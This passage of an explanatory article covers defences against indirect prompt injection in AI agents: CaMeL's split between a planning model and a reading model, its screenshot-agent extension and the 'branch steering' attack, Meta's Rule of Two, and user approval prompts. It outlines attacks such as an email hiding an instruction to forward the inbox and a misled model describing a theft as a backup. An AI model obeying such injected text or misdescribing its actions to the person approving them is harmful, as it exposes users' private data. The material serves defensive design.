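*Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents an adaptive method, from a study of 14 models, that isolates individual variables. Isolating variables avoids the problem in *VPI-Bench*, whose two groups of agents differed in too many ways for a fair comparison. Salbego lists documents, tool results, tickets and pages as examples of where injected instructions appear, and any of these might contain an image.

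### Designs that limit what a misled model can do

Designers can build a system so that a hostile instruction achieves little even if a model follows it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., March 2025) introduced CaMeL, which does this by separating the model that plans a task from the model that reads untrusted material. For example, if a user asks an assistant to find the restaurant's address in Anna's latest email and send it to Ben, one model plans those steps and another reads the email.

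1. The planning model receives the request and a list of tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches Anna's email, extracts the restaurant's address, looks up Ben in the user's contacts and sends Ben the restaurant's address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a model, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and attaches a label recording where the text came from.
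3. A second model reads the email and returns the restaurant's address. This model has no tools, so it can't send or delete anything.
4. The interpreter labels the restaurant's address as coming from Anna's email, and Ben's email address as coming from the contacts. The planning model sees neither.
5. Before sending the message, the interpreter checks the labels against the operator's rules. If the rules allow messages to anyone in the user's contacts, it sends the message to Ben.

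Suppose Anna's email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The reading model may follow it, but it can only return the wrong text in place of the restaurant's address, because the program has no step that forwards an inbox and the reading model cannot add one. Ben might still receive a false address, since CaMeL controls which actions are taken but does not check whether an email's contents are true. If the program had taken the recipient from the email, the label would have shown this, and the interpreter could have blocked the action or prompted the user for approval.

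Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks for agents. It completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees, while an undefended system completed 84%. CaMeL typically used nearly three times as many tokens, and it requires someone to write the rules. It is poorly suited to requests such as "do what Anna's email asks", because the planning model can't write a program without knowing what the email asks. AgentDojo's tasks use text, but the separation does not depend on recognising an attack, so it should limit an instruction in a picture just as well.

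This design is harder to apply to the agents most exposed to images, those that work from screenshots, because they normally need to look at the screen before choosing each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, a paper from January 2026, the planning model writes the whole plan in advance, with branches for the different screens that might appear. An injected instruction can't add a step, but an attacker can alter what is on the screen so that the agent takes the wrong branch. The researchers call this branch steering, and it needs further defences. On OSWorld, a test of computer use, their design kept at most 57% of the performance of the leading models, a much larger loss than CaMeL's seven percentage points on text tasks.

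Limits on permissions are simpler to apply. Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, from October 2025, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. A service that captions strangers' photographs needs only the first. An agent that reads strangers' photographs and replies to their senders needs the first and third, so it would have to work without private data. Some harm is still possible under the rule, since an agent without private data could still publish an attacker's advertisement or delete a public page.

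### Asking the user first

Many designs depend on a person to approve risky actions. Google includes user confirmation among Gemini's defences, and Trail of Bits recommended it too. A confirmation request would have stopped the theft of calendar data in Trail of Bits' demonstration if the user had noticed the unfamiliar recipient and refused.

The difficulty is that hostile requests are rare among harmless ones. Suppose an agent asks for approval 50 times a day, and one request in 10,000 results from an injection. The user would see a hostile request about once every 200 days:

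10,000 ÷ 50 = 200

A user who has approved harmless requests for months may stop reading them. If the agent asks only about actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and messages to new recipients, the user is more likely to read each request. An agent that works overnight has nobody to ask, so it must either wait or skip the action.

The user also needs to see what they are approving. A misled model might describe a theft as a backup, so ordinary software should display the actual recipient and content from the tool call. Even then, the user may not recognise an attack. In the Ghostcommit test, a developer who saw the exact change would have had to work out that a list of numbers contained the project's secrets.
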